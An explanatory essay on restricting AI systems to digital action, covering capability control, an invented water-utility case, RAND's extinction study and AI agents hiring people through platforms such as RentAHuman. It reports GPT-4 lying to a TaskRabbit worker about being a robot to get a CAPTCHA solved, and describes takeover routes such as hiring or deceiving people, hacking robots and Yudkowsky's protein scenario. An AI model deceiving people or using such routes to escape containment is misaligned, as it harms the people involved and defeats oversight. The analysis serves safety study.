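# Restricting AI Systems to Digital Action: What It Prevents, What It Leaves Open and How to Check It

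## What a digital-only restriction is

A digital-only restriction is a rule that an AI system may act only on data and software and may not command physical equipment. A system under such a rule can write text, run programs, search a database or fill in a web form, but it may not turn a motor or open a valve. Philosophers and AI researchers discussed versions of the idea at least as early as 2012. They had in mind hypothetical machines far more intelligent than people, and hoped that a system with fewer ways to act would have fewer ways to do damage. The same rule can apply to an ordinary AI office assistant that reads files and sends email but may not control machinery.

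### Actions and effects

A digital action changes data or the state of a program, for example by saving a file, sending a message or placing an order. An actuator is any device that turns a signal into a physical change, such as a motor, a valve or a laboratory robot. Direct actuation happens when the AI system itself issues the command that an actuator carries out. An indirect physical effect is a physical change that a person, a firm or another machine makes in response to the system's digital output. A digital-only restriction forbids direct actuation but does not, on its own, forbid indirect physical effects.

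An assistant with access to a building's networked thermostat can turn on the boiler by sending a setting of 23 degrees. This is direct actuation, which a digital-only restriction bars. The restriction still allows the assistant to email the caretaker and ask for the same setting. If the caretaker turns the dial to 23, the rooms get just as warm, and the only difference is that the caretaker could have refused.

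A digital-only restriction concerns interfaces, meaning which commands the system can issue and what receives them. A print command drives rollers and a motor, so on a strict reading it is direct actuation, although the worst likely outcome is wasted paper. When an assistant orders forty bags of cement online, its action is purely digital, although a lorry then delivers a tonne of cement. (If a robot in the warehouse picks the bags, the effect is still indirect, because the retailer's own software accepts the order and commands the robot.) A rule based on consequences would allow the printing and scrutinise the cement order, whereas a digital-only restriction does the reverse.

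Some consequences of digital action matter even though they never become physical. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviews AI systems that act in digital, social, virtual and physical settings. It describes digital action as "already social action" and points out that cancelling a booking or posting in a community changes other people's surroundings.

The form of a command does not reliably show whether it will have a physical effect. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic previewed a shared specification through which AI systems can operate microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists*, called it the company's first foray into physical AI. According to Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview*, driver software reduces each device to simple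 "read" and "write" commands, which can, for example, get or set a temperature. The AI system can issue these through the Model Context Protocol (a common way of connecting AI applications to outside software), a command line or code files, all of which also carry ordinary office work. A command to set an instrument's temperature therefore looks much like a command to change a number in a spreadsheet. An assurance that a system "only calls software" does not establish that it is digital-only, so somebody has to check what the calls ultimately control.

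### Tools, agents and what surrounds them

A tool is a software function that the AI system may call, such as sending an email or querying a database. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by calling tools in a loop, using each result to choose the next step. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep a program's effects inside it. An allow-list is a list of permitted tools, addresses or values, and whatever enforces the list refuses everything else. Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as pumps, power lines and factories, as distinct from the computers that hold a firm's documents and email. In a firm that has both, a digital-only restriction is largely a rule that no tool may reach the operational technology.

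None of these things is part of the AI model itself. Zhu and Cai write the whole arrangement as

S = (M, H, E, U)

where M is the model, H the harness (the software around the model, which supplies its instructions, memory, tools, passwords and approval steps), E the environment in which actions take effect, and U the user or institution that delegates authority. A digital-only restriction is a statement about H and E. M can stay exactly as it was: one and the same model may answer letters in one office and drive a liquid handler in a laboratory down the road. Zhu and Cai note that a model can reason well and have no authority to act, and that a weak model can hold broad credentials. It follows that "this model is digital-only" is a loose way of talking. The description fits a particular deployment, and it may stop being true on the afternoon that someone adds a tool.

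### The range of arrangements

People can apply the label "digital-only" to very different systems. The most limited is a model that only answers questions. Its text appears on a screen, and a person takes any further action. Zhu and Cai exclude such ordinary chat systems from their review because these systems have no external path to action.

A model that writes and runs code in a sandbox can do more, since it can test its own work, but its actions change only what is inside the sandbox. Many coding agents work roughly like this. They search a collection of source code, edit files, run tests and propose a change, which a person can inspect line by line and often undo. The isolation is rarely complete. Zhu and Cai warn that installing outside software packages and opening network access both give attackers more opportunities. Code also leaves the sandbox when someone accepts it, and then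 runs wherever the software it is part of runs.

The next group is agents with tools that act on live services. If the tool is structured, each call names an operation and its arguments ("create invoice, £40, this customer"), so the service can check who is calling, reject malformed requests and keep a record. An allow-list fits this kind of access well, but Zhu and Cai observe that a sequence of individually permitted calls can add up to something impermissible.

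Access to a browser or a whole desktop restricts an agent less. The agent looks at the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard, so it can operate old or proprietary programs that offer no structured access. Zhu and Cai describe the choice as a trade-off between explicit meaning and reach, because a graphical interface covers almost any visible control but makes it harder to verify what a given click did. This is awkward for a digital-only restriction, since a click is the same action whether the page is a newspaper or the control panel of a pump.

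At the far end of the range, an agent with email, payments and a browser works on live accounts for days. It can write to strangers and hire a courier, but it still counts as digital-only because it controls no actuator.

Zhu and Cai offer three scales for telling such systems apart. Delegated authority runs from recommending an action, through reversible action under approval, to changing things directly. Temporal persistence runs from a single reply to obligations that recur over months. Environmental coupling runs from software that an operator can reset to shared social and physical surroundings where effects are hard to reverse. A digital-only restriction limits one part of the coupling scale and does not change the authority or persistence the operator has set. Zhu and Cai argue that a laboratory system that runs only allow-listed procedures behind hardware safety interlocks may deserve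 more trust than an apparently less consequential agent with unrestricted network access and credentials. They have not measured this, but their argument is a good reason not to assume that a digital-only system is low risk.

### Where the idea comes from

The older proposals differ in what they would take away from the system, which matters to anyone who cites them to support a restriction today.

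Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, studied an Oracle AI, a system that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They saw no strong reason to think that machine intelligence would stop at the human level, and they worried that a superintelligent system could steer the future according to goals that its makers had got wrong. Solving that problem in general had proved harder than expected, so they turned to the narrower problem of making an Oracle AI safe, and found that it too "presents considerable challenges".

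Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, later listed the oracle as an example of AI confinement, meaning restrictions built into an AI's hardware or software that limit its ability to affect the rest of the world. A stricter example was an AI with no connection to the world at all, perhaps while its makers test it. They also noted other researchers' argument that connecting an AI to the world could sometimes be safer. Even then, they wrote, the disconnected AI would count as confined, since "confinement does not necessarily increase safety". Likewise, calling an AI "digital-only" describes how it is restricted and does not imply that the restriction makes it safer.

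Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wanted to withhold a single step. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, was criticising a charity that hoped to give a future superintelligence goals in harmony with human ones. He described an AI agent as a program with two instructions:

1. Calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D.
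2. Execute A.

A "tool AI" still does the calculation, but instead of executing A, it gives the user a readable summary of A, its likely results and the alternatives. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one to a driver, who is free to ignore it. His first main reason for favouring tools was that complex plans usually fail unless people can test and correct them, and a tool lets people do this before anything irreversible happens. His second was that a program that only displays a calculation is not trying to maximise anything, so it has no motive to trick its user. He disagreed on this point with the literature on oracles, which he thought took for granted that an oracle was an agent "trapped in a box". One objection was that a tool would have to gather data, which is itself a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that it could treat its data as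 fixed or collect more through a predetermined set of safe, simple actions, which is effectively an allow-list.

Karnofsky used "tool" to mean an entire AI system that advises but does not act. This can mislead present-day readers, because the word now refers to a function that an agent calls, very often to take an action.

Karnofsky's proposal drew objections. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, in his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, classified tool AI as a "non-self-modifying planning" kind of oracle. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* added that people can misuse even a safely boxed tool or oracle. In November 2021, a commenter in the LessWrong thread *Open thread is presumably the best place for a low-effort questions* called the line between tool AI and agent AI "very slippery and unprincipled". To this commenter, language models such as GPT-3 suggested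 that capable systems have agency by default and that it is hard to keep out. This is a serious problem for Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no motives, but less of one for his practical suggestion, because an engineer can still choose not to connect the part that executes actions.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also co-wrote the oracle paper, called the wider family of methods capability control. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines a capability control method as one that tries to prevent bad outcomes by restricting what an AI can do. Its counterpart, motivation selection, tries to shape what the AI wants to do. Bostrom's capability controls included boxing (limiting the channels through which the system acts), incentives, stunting (limiting its abilities) and tripwires (checks that detect trouble and shut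 the system down). In a 2014 discussion of the book for the IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, John Danaher explained the logic of boxing. An AI with high intelligence, the right information and a wide array of actuators (which he used broadly to mean any way of acting on the world) could pose a grave threat, so one limits the information it receives and the actions it can perform.

Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) reported two examples that Bostrom gave of capability control: denying the AI access to the internet, and giving it no "physical manipulators such as robotic arms". Most modern arrangements called digital-only withhold physical manipulators but allow internet access. Bostrom thought capability controls were useful in the early stages of development, but he did not expect them to contain a superintelligence for long, since it might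 trick its human gatekeepers into letting it out.

Another approach is to restrict the subjects a model considers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes one such proposal, called "STEM AI". Developers would train the model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use tools for inspecting its internal workings to make sure that it was not considering anything else. This is meant to keep it from modelling human beings, because a system without a detailed picture of human behaviour should be much worse at deceiving people. Hubinger notes that a model that considers only permitted subjects could still create other models that consider forbidden ones. He adds that the restriction could massively limit the system's usefulness, and that it rules out help with AI alignment (making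 AI systems pursue the goals people intend), which requires thinking about humans.

STEM AI does not ban machinery. Hubinger expected its value to come from work on things like protein folding and nanotechnology, and people would then build the results. His "sandbox" limits the AI's subject matter, whereas engineers usually use the word for a closed computing environment. "Microscope AI", a similar proposal in the same paper, is more restrictive. Researchers train a predictive model, check that it is not pursuing any objective of its own, and then study what it has learned. People make the decisions, and no AI agent acts at all.

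An agent with email, payments and a browser falls outside all of these proposals. It does more than answer questions, carries out its own choices, has internet access and deals with people. Any safety the older arguments establish for oracles, tools, boxes or STEM AI does not carry over to such an agent just because it also has no robotic hardware.

### An invented example: the water utility's assistant

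The following case is invented. A water utility gives its office staff an AI assistant, an agent with eight tools.

| Tool | What the assistant can do with it | Who or what receives the result |
|---|---|---|
| Document reader | Read the utility's documents | The assistant only |
| Sensor data | Read a copy of the readings from the network's sensors | The assistant only |
| Offline code | Run programs in a sandbox with no network connection | The assistant only |
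| Draft reports | Write reports in draft | Office staff |
| Internal email | Send messages to colleagues inside the utility | Any employee |
| Work orders | Raise maintenance work orders | Maintenance crews |
| Spare parts | Order parts up to £500 | Outside suppliers |
| Web browser | Browse the web | Outside websites |

None of the eight moves a valve. The valves and pumps are part of the utility's operational technology, and operators in the control room control them from their own screens. The assistant receives a copy of the sensor readings but has no tool for sending anything back to the equipment. By the definitions above, the utility can describe its assistant as digital-only.

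The assistant is nevertheless well along the range of arrangements, because it is an agent, it spends money, and four of its tools reach people, firms or computers outside its control as soon as it uses them. For example, it could misread the sensor data and raise a work order to close a valve that should stay open. If a technician then followed the order and closed the valve, that would be an indirect physical effect, which the restriction permits.

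## Deciding which risks the restriction should remove

The argument that a digital-only system cannot hurt anyone covers fewer harms than it seems to, though people often adopt the restriction because they want to make that claim.

### The argument in premises

Take some class of harm, such as injuries from machinery. A physical act is any movement or change that a machine or a person carries out, such as a valve closing or a hand pouring a liquid. The argument then runs:

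1. The system can cause a harm of this class only by causing a physical act.
2. The system can cause a physical act only through an actuator that it commands.
3. The system commands no actuator.
4. Therefore the system cannot cause a harm of this class.

The argument is valid, so if the three premises are true, the conclusion must be too. If the system did cause such a harm, it would have caused a physical act (premise 1) through an actuator under its command (premise 2), but there is no such actuator (premise 3).

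Anyone making the argument can pick a class of harm for which premise 1 is true. An engineer can check premise 3 by tracing what each tool controls. Premise 3 has to mean that the system cannot command an actuator, because a system without permission to command one may still be able to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of how AI could contribute to catastrophe, points out that a system's technical access may exceed its authorisation and that operators may widen its role after deployment.

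The argument depends mainly on premise 2, and whether that premise is true depends on what "cause" means. If a system causes a physical act only by direct actuation, premise 2 is true by definition, but premise 1 is false for most harms, because people can also bring them about on the system's instructions. If "cause" also covers indirect physical effects, premise 1 is much easier to satisfy, but premise 2 is false, as the caretaker and boiler example shows. The argument looks stronger than it is when someone reads premise 1 in the wide sense and premise 2 in the narrow one.

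The idea behind premise 2 is sound. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a system's ability to describe an action in text does not mean it can perform that action. A model can write perfect instructions for draining a reservoir without being able to drain it. To carry out the operation, it needs an interface and the credentials and permissions to use it. In their example, a system with read-only access to a database can still describe a change to the records but cannot make one.

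The same analysis also shows the limits of the idea. Sienicki and Sienicki list software tools, communication interfaces, organisational workflows and "a human who acts on its output" among the channels through which an AI system can have external effects. A description can therefore be enough to cause such effects if the reader is able and willing to carry it out. They answer the objection that AI has no body in the same way, arguing that a robotic body can widen a system's options but that a system can have serious influence without one. They add that containment can fail without a technical "escape", because operators grant broad access for convenience and users act on plain text.

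### Three groups of risk

The two senses of "cause" give a way to sort risks into three groups. If a harm can happen only through machinery that the system itself commands, the restriction removes it. If the harm needs physical work that anybody could do, the restriction makes it depend on other people or machines, and usually slows it down. If the harm needs no physical work, the restriction does not affect it.

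The restriction removes risks such as a collision involving a vehicle the system drives, a hand crushed by a robot arm it controls, and a control error that puts too much chlorine in a tank. It does so whatever the cause of the failure, whether a programming mistake, a poorly chosen goal or an attacker's instructions. Nobody has to predict how the model will behave, which is a considerable advantage because such predictions are hard. But the guarantee covers only this system, so the same robot arm can still crush a hand under another controller.

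Sabotage, biological harm and a takeover that needs factories and maintenance are dependent risks, because the system would need a person to do the physical work, a laboratory, or a control system that it had broken into. A route is a chain of steps from a digital output of the system to a physical effect, and a checkpoint is a step where a person or program can refuse to pass the action on. The restriction lengthens the route but does not add a checkpoint. If a firm's software automatically turns every incoming order into a machine instruction, the extra step does not make the route safer. The protection therefore has to come from the people or programs on the route, and the operator has to identify them.

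The untouched risks are the largest group, and each has its own reason for being there.

- Intrusion into a computer changes or exposes data, and the intruder needs only a network connection.
- Fraud moves money, which for most purposes means changing entries in accounts.
- Data theft is complete as soon as the data arrives somewhere else.
- Manipulation works on what people believe or decide, and words are enough for it.
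- Copying the model means transferring files. Running the copy takes hardware and electricity, but other people already supply both for rent.
- Automated AI research consists largely of writing and running programs. Sienicki and Sienicki cite AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system that improved algorithms and computing infrastructure, including components that developers use to train AI.

Sienicki and Sienicki note that hardware production may remain a bottleneck for AI research even when other stages get faster. The restriction doesn't cause this bottleneck, since a system that could control a robot arm would face the same shortage of chips.

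The harms that the restriction leaves untouched can be very large. RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on national security, ran a crisis exercise in which participants advised the US president on a cyberattack. After about a week of game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. The agents were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure and undermining economies and militaries, with no known motive. The scenario is fictional and isn't evidence of how likely such a crisis is, but it describes a national emergency caused by agents that control no robots.

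Some physical harms also belong in the untouched group. Suppose a model reviews inspection photographs and rates a cracked bridge as sound, so nobody closes the bridge and it falls. No one had to carry out a physical act, so premise 1 fails even in the wide sense. The outcome would be the same whether or not the model had actuators. Sorting risks by whether the damage is physical would therefore misclassify this one.

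### The case for the restriction

The best argument for a digital-only restriction concerns the dependent risks. Physical work is slow. An agent can send thousands of messages in the time it takes a courier to find the right entrance, and the delay gives people time in which they may notice that something is wrong. Physical work is also visible. It involves deliveries, invoices and strangers on the premises, and it tends to make people ask what the equipment is for. Most importantly, a restricted system has to ask people to carry out every movement, which gives them many more chances to refuse than if the system controlled the motor itself.

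Today's AI systems also depend on people to supply their data centres with electricity, cooling and spare parts. Some of the worst imaginable outcomes would therefore shut down the system that caused them, because they would harm too many of the people who keep it running.

Sienicki and Sienicki offer a compact way to describe what the restriction changes. They write a system's potential for consequential action on its own as

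Π = g(C, A, X, P, S)

where C is capability, A autonomy, X external access, P persistence over time and S strategic competence, meaning the ability to plan around the responses of others. A digital-only restriction narrows X and leaves the other four as they were. The formula yields no numbers, because Sienicki and Sienicki specify neither the function g nor any scale for its inputs. But X has a practical attraction. An operator can limit access by removing a tool, without understanding how the model works inside.

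In RAND's *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a human can) came to control large numbers of robots. They argue that losing control of an AI agent would have greater consequences if the agent had a body. A robot in a home or a refinery would be like an untrustworthy employee, already inside and able to act. They worry most about general intelligence in a robot that moves freely, handles objects skilfully and carries its own computing power. They recommend building robots for specialised jobs and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. A digital-only restriction prevents the AI system it covers from becoming part of such a combination.

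Millions of robots are already in use, counting autonomous vehicles and drones. In the same paper, Vermeer and colleagues warn that an attacker might one day need only a single software update or hack to take command of many of them. Withholding robots from an AI system does not secure the robots that other people own. If the system can break into one, it can control an actuator, and premise 3 is false.

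### RAND's study of extinction risk

The most direct attempt to work out what an AI would need to kill everyone also comes from RAND, which published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, worked on the report with an engineer and a mathematician, and described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025).

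The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They reasoned that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis by examining three threats that people commonly regard as existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would want to, and they did not estimate probabilities. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction, because some people would survive it.

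Nuclear weapons did not meet this test. Vermeer wrote that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and burning the most fuel-dense places on Earth would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The team considered three ways AI might bring about a nuclear war: a government could give AI a role in the decision, AI could deceive the people who make the decision, or it could gain unauthorised control. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, the team found "no plausible way" for any of these to end in extinction.

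The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team nevertheless judged extinction plausible if an AI could also reach communities that isolated themselves. In the passages of the report that The Sociable quotes, the team is more guarded, saying it could neither determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

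The climate scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, if only near the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. Vermeer wrote that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to arrange production on that scale and hide it from international monitors. The report calls this a true extinction threat but says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

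From the three scenarios the team drew up a list of capabilities. To cause extinction, an AI would need all four:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- integration with key cyber-physical systems, meaning computer systems that control physical equipment, such as chemical plants or weapons launchers
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection.

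Scientific American reports Vermeer's conclusion that an AI would fail without all four, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. This seems to strongly support a digital-only restriction, which targets the second item and makes the third harder to achieve. The restriction doesn't affect the AI's objective or its ability to persuade.

Two details weaken that support. In the report, the team expects an AI to reach nuclear systems through "cyber interfaces, not physical interfaces", so withholding robots would not block the integration they had in mind. The restriction has to close the network path too. In the pathogen scenario, as The Sociable summarises it, an AI would need either human assistance or generally capable robots. People can therefore substitute for actuators in RAND's analysis, so it does not support premise 2.

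The maintenance requirement is better evidence. The report considers an AI that spreads disease by drone and concludes that, after enough deaths, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". This physical limit applies to present systems however intelligent they are.

### The case against

Yudkowsky described a well-known scenario in 2008 to show how little physical access a very intelligent system might need. The system learns to design proteins that do specified jobs. It emails its designs to laboratories that make biological molecules to order and ship them by courier. It then pays, blackmails or fools one person into mixing the contents of the parcels. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which builds better machines, until the system has its own manufacturing equipment. Yudkowsky imagined the whole sequence might take about a week.

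The system in this story only ever sends messages, and the only actuators it commands, at the very end, are ones it had other people make. Premise 3 becomes false by the end, even though no one ever connects the system to a machine. Yudkowsky presented the story as one path he happened to think of, and argued that a system would look for another if that path were blocked.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page of the book's online supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, answers the objection that a digital system cannot affect people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a computer with an internet connection does little to confine an AI. The system can pay people, trick them or ask them for help, as some crime bosses have done to run their organisations from prison. It can also do whatever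 a remote worker or a hacker can do from a keyboard.

They also write that today's robots seem to be limited more by their software than by their hardware, so a sufficiently capable AI could make good use of existing machines. It might take them over by hacking or deception, or companies might hand them over. Finally, they suggest that a superintelligence might not need robots, and that a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory might be enough.

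The Existential Risk Observatory (2025) objects instead to RAND's choice of question. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, it asks why an advanced AI would confine itself to three methods, and argues that taking control requires far fewer deaths than killing everyone. Its example is the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million people (roughly 0.01%) and led the country to surrender. The Observatory argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

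A reader replied in the comments that RAND had limited its scope deliberately and that losing control does not make nuclear weapons any more capable of killing everyone. This is a fair defence of the study, but it is less help to someone who wants to cite the study in favour of a restriction, because most people want to avoid conquest as well as extinction.

The distinction matters especially for the maintenance argument. An AI that killed its maintainers would lose its power supply, but if it took control and left them alive, it would keep its power and they might continue replacing its failed hard drives for years.

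Sienicki and Sienicki separate three outcomes that such debates tend to run together: human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent human disempowerment, in which people survive but lose any real influence over the future and any means of getting it back. RAND examined only extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki also divide the probability of an existential outcome, E, according to whether it involves a civilisation-scale catastrophe, C:

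P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

The second term includes a gradual loss of human influence, in which institutions hand over decisions one by one, each for sensible reasons, until nobody can reverse the arrangement. Software that gives advice and makes decisions can cause much of this loss. A digital-only restriction may therefore reduce the first term, but there is little reason to expect it to reduce the second.

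### Which claims need a superhuman system

The two sides disagree partly because they have AI systems of different ability in mind. Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario needs abilities well beyond those of human experts. Programs such as AlphaFold can now predict the shapes of many proteins, which was out of reach when he wrote, but designing a set of proteins that assemble themselves into a general-purpose factory is a much larger step. A hired assistant would not make that step easier, because the assistant would do only the physical work and the system would still have to work out the science. The one-week timetable also assumes that almost everything works the first time, which rarely happens in laboratory work.

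The claim that a superintelligence could "readily" take charge of robots is similar. An intruder does not need superhuman ability to break into a badly secured robot, but might well need it to take over whichever robots are useful and keep them while their owners try to get them back.

Other parts of the case against the restriction hold for present systems. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions language models that planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and another that, without trying to, led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. These cases show that a system's text can get people to go somewhere. They are weaker evidence that people would carry out dangerous requests, because people risk little by going to a parade, and most would want a reason before mixing unlabelled chemicals.

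The risks that the restriction leaves untouched also don't depend on superhuman ability. Criminals of ordinary intelligence commit fraud, steal data and break into computers every day using only a keyboard. An AI system that can do the work of a competent remote employee can do a good deal of harm if it acts dishonestly.

The case for the restriction also depends on the state of technology. Physical work is slow and visible at present, and a system with ordinary abilities cannot get round that. People's ability to refuse a system's requests is a less secure protection. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that reviewers need adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to say no, and that routine approval without real scrutiny offers little protection. A busy storekeeper may lack all of these, even when the system is an ordinary office assistant. A system far better than people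 at persuasion might get past even a careful reviewer.

The need for human upkeep could disappear without superintelligence if there were enough robots that could do repairs such as replacing a cooling pump, and factories that could make more of them. Vermeer and colleagues cite a 2024 assessment that widespread use of humanoid robots within a decade "appears increasingly feasible". Data-centre owners would buy these robots to save on wages, and an operator that keeps its own AI system digital-only can't control whether they do. An argument that depends on human maintainers therefore needs rechecking every year or so.

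Proving that a digital-only system cannot cause a certain harm also requires ruling out every route to it, while Yudkowsky needs only one route that works to show that it can. RAND's team examined three families of routes. But a route with undemonstrated steps is weak evidence about a system that exists now, and Sienicki and Sienicki rightly insist that each step in a chain needs its own support.

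For a system at roughly today's level, an operator can reasonably claim that the restriction removes the risk of harm from machinery the system would otherwise control. The operator can also claim that the restriction delays the dependent risks somewhat, provided it has checked which people are involved in each route to harm. For a system far more capable than people, it would be unwise to count on this delay, because the strongest arguments against the restriction are about such systems.

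### The water utility's risks

The invented water utility can sort its risks in the same way. A burst main appears twice in the table because the restriction prevents the assistant from bursting a pipe with a pump, but doesn't prevent a pipe from bursting by itself after a reassuring report. The £500 limit on orders also matters, but it is a separate control that would work just as well if the assistant could act physically.

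| Risk | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant runs a pump too hard and bursts a main | Removed | It has no tool that sends commands to pumps |
| It misreads the sensor data and raises a work order to close the wrong valve | Dependent | A technician has to close the valve and can question the order |
| It orders the wrong seal, which later fails inside a pump | Dependent | A supplier has to send the seal and a crew has to fit it |
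| It sends a map of the pipe network to an outside website | Untouched | Only data moves |
| It orders £480 of parts from a fraudulent supplier | Untouched | The money is gone whether or not anything arrives |
| It reports that a corroding main is sound, and the main bursts | Untouched | Nobody has to do anything for the pipe to fail |

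## Tracing physical effects through people

A system that controls no machinery can still get a person to do the physical work. People act on its output in four ways: they follow instructions at work, do a task for pay, are persuaded or deceived by the system, or unknowingly carry out one step of a larger plan. The point at which someone could stop the action differs in each case, as does what that person would need to know to refuse.

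| Why the person acts | Checkpoint | What the person must know to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| It looks like part of the job | The employee, or a supervisor who releases the instruction | That software wrote it, what it is based on and what the action will do |
| Somebody is paying | The worker, the marketplace that lists the task, or whoever controls the money | Who is asking and what the result is for |
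| The system has persuaded or deceived them | The person, or anyone they consult | Which of the system's claims are false |
| The task is a harmless-looking step in a larger plan | Somebody who can see several steps at once | What the other steps are |

This knowledge is harder to get further down the table. A technician can call a supervisor and ask what a valve feeds, but even a careful courier has no way to find out what six other couriers are carrying.

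### Instructions at work

Employees usually act on an instruction because it arrived through the normal channel. This is sensible, but it gives an AI system with access to that channel the same authority as the people who normally use it.

Bhatt, in *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*, calls the menu of requests that an agent can make to people a "Human API", after the interfaces that programs use to call one another. In his example, a clinician who signs off a treatment plan exercises authority, while one whom an agent merely prompts to check a patient for fever is "functioning as a thermometer". An operator could truthfully describe both arrangements as having a human in the loop. By the same reasoning, a technician who is told only to close valve 14 is working as an actuator, because the technician can refuse but has no grounds for doing so.

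This gets worse as the number of requests grows. Bhatt suggests that a content moderator with too many AI-flagged posts may start approving them by default or stop reading them. He argues this without measuring it, but an employer that controls the tools could easily adopt two of his remedies. One is to log every request an agent makes to a person, including what happened to the answer. The other is to cap the number of requests per hour, as software services already do with calls from other programs.

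### Hiring

The best-known case of an AI system recruiting a worker dates from early 2023, when the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. The model needed the answer to a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer.

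The testers pointed the model to TaskRabbit, and a researcher operated the website for it. The test therefore showed that the model could write a lie that worked, but not that it could find, hire and pay somebody by itself. The job was also entirely digital. The worker asked the right question but had no way to check the reply.

RentAHuman, a marketplace that Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched on 1 February 2026, supplies most of what the testers had to do by hand. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, describes how an agent uses it:

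1. A developer connects the agent to the platform through the Model Context Protocol or a conventional programming interface.
2. The agent searches a directory of people by location and hourly rate. It messages one of them directly or posts a task, which the site calls a bounty, and people apply.
3. The platform holds the agent's payment in escrow while the work is under way.
4. The worker does the job and uploads proof, typically a time-stamped or geotagged photograph.
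5. The agent checks the proof and releases the money.

After the first step, no person needs to take part on the hiring side. According to the instructions for RentAHuman's connector, an agent can register its own account, or the developer can link it to a human operator. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman* lists payment by card or stablecoin (a cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value) and mentions spending controls on the agent's wallet. These controls are an operator's most dependable checkpoint on this route, because they work even if the worker suspects nothing.

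It is harder to establish how much work gets done. On 18 February 2026, Semafor reported more than 11,000 job advertisements. In March, Becher reported 11,300 active tasks for more than 590,000 registered workers, and Tani told her that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs.

An independent count in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) was far lower. It included every task that the platform's public interface returned on 20 February, a total of 303. The home page was advertising 12,049 "total bounties" at the time, which is exactly the number of places for workers across the 303 tasks. One task can have many places, since it can ask for 500 people to follow the same social media account. The advertised total therefore seems to have counted places rather than tasks, and the press figures of about 11,000 probably did too.

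Of the 303 tasks, 168 were open, 50 cancelled, 39 assigned to a worker, 9 partly filled and 37 marked as completed. But 35 of the 37 completed tasks had no recorded worker, because whoever posts a task can close it at any time. Some people may have done the work without credit. One of the two researchers applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as required and sent a screenshot, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Tani's 5,500 is the company's own figure and is hard to reconcile with these records, unless it also counts places or activity rose very quickly.

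The number of people on the site has since levelled off. In July, JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* reported the platform's figure of more than 776,000 sign-ups. In early December, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertised more than 787,000 profiles listing over 100 countries but gave no count of completed tasks. Profile counts measure how many people would like paid work, and the company's early income is also weak evidence of hiring. According to Liteplo's profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, the company reached $20,000 of monthly recurring revenue within two weeks, but about 2,000 workers buying the site's $9.99 subscription for verified accounts would bring that in without anyone completing a task.

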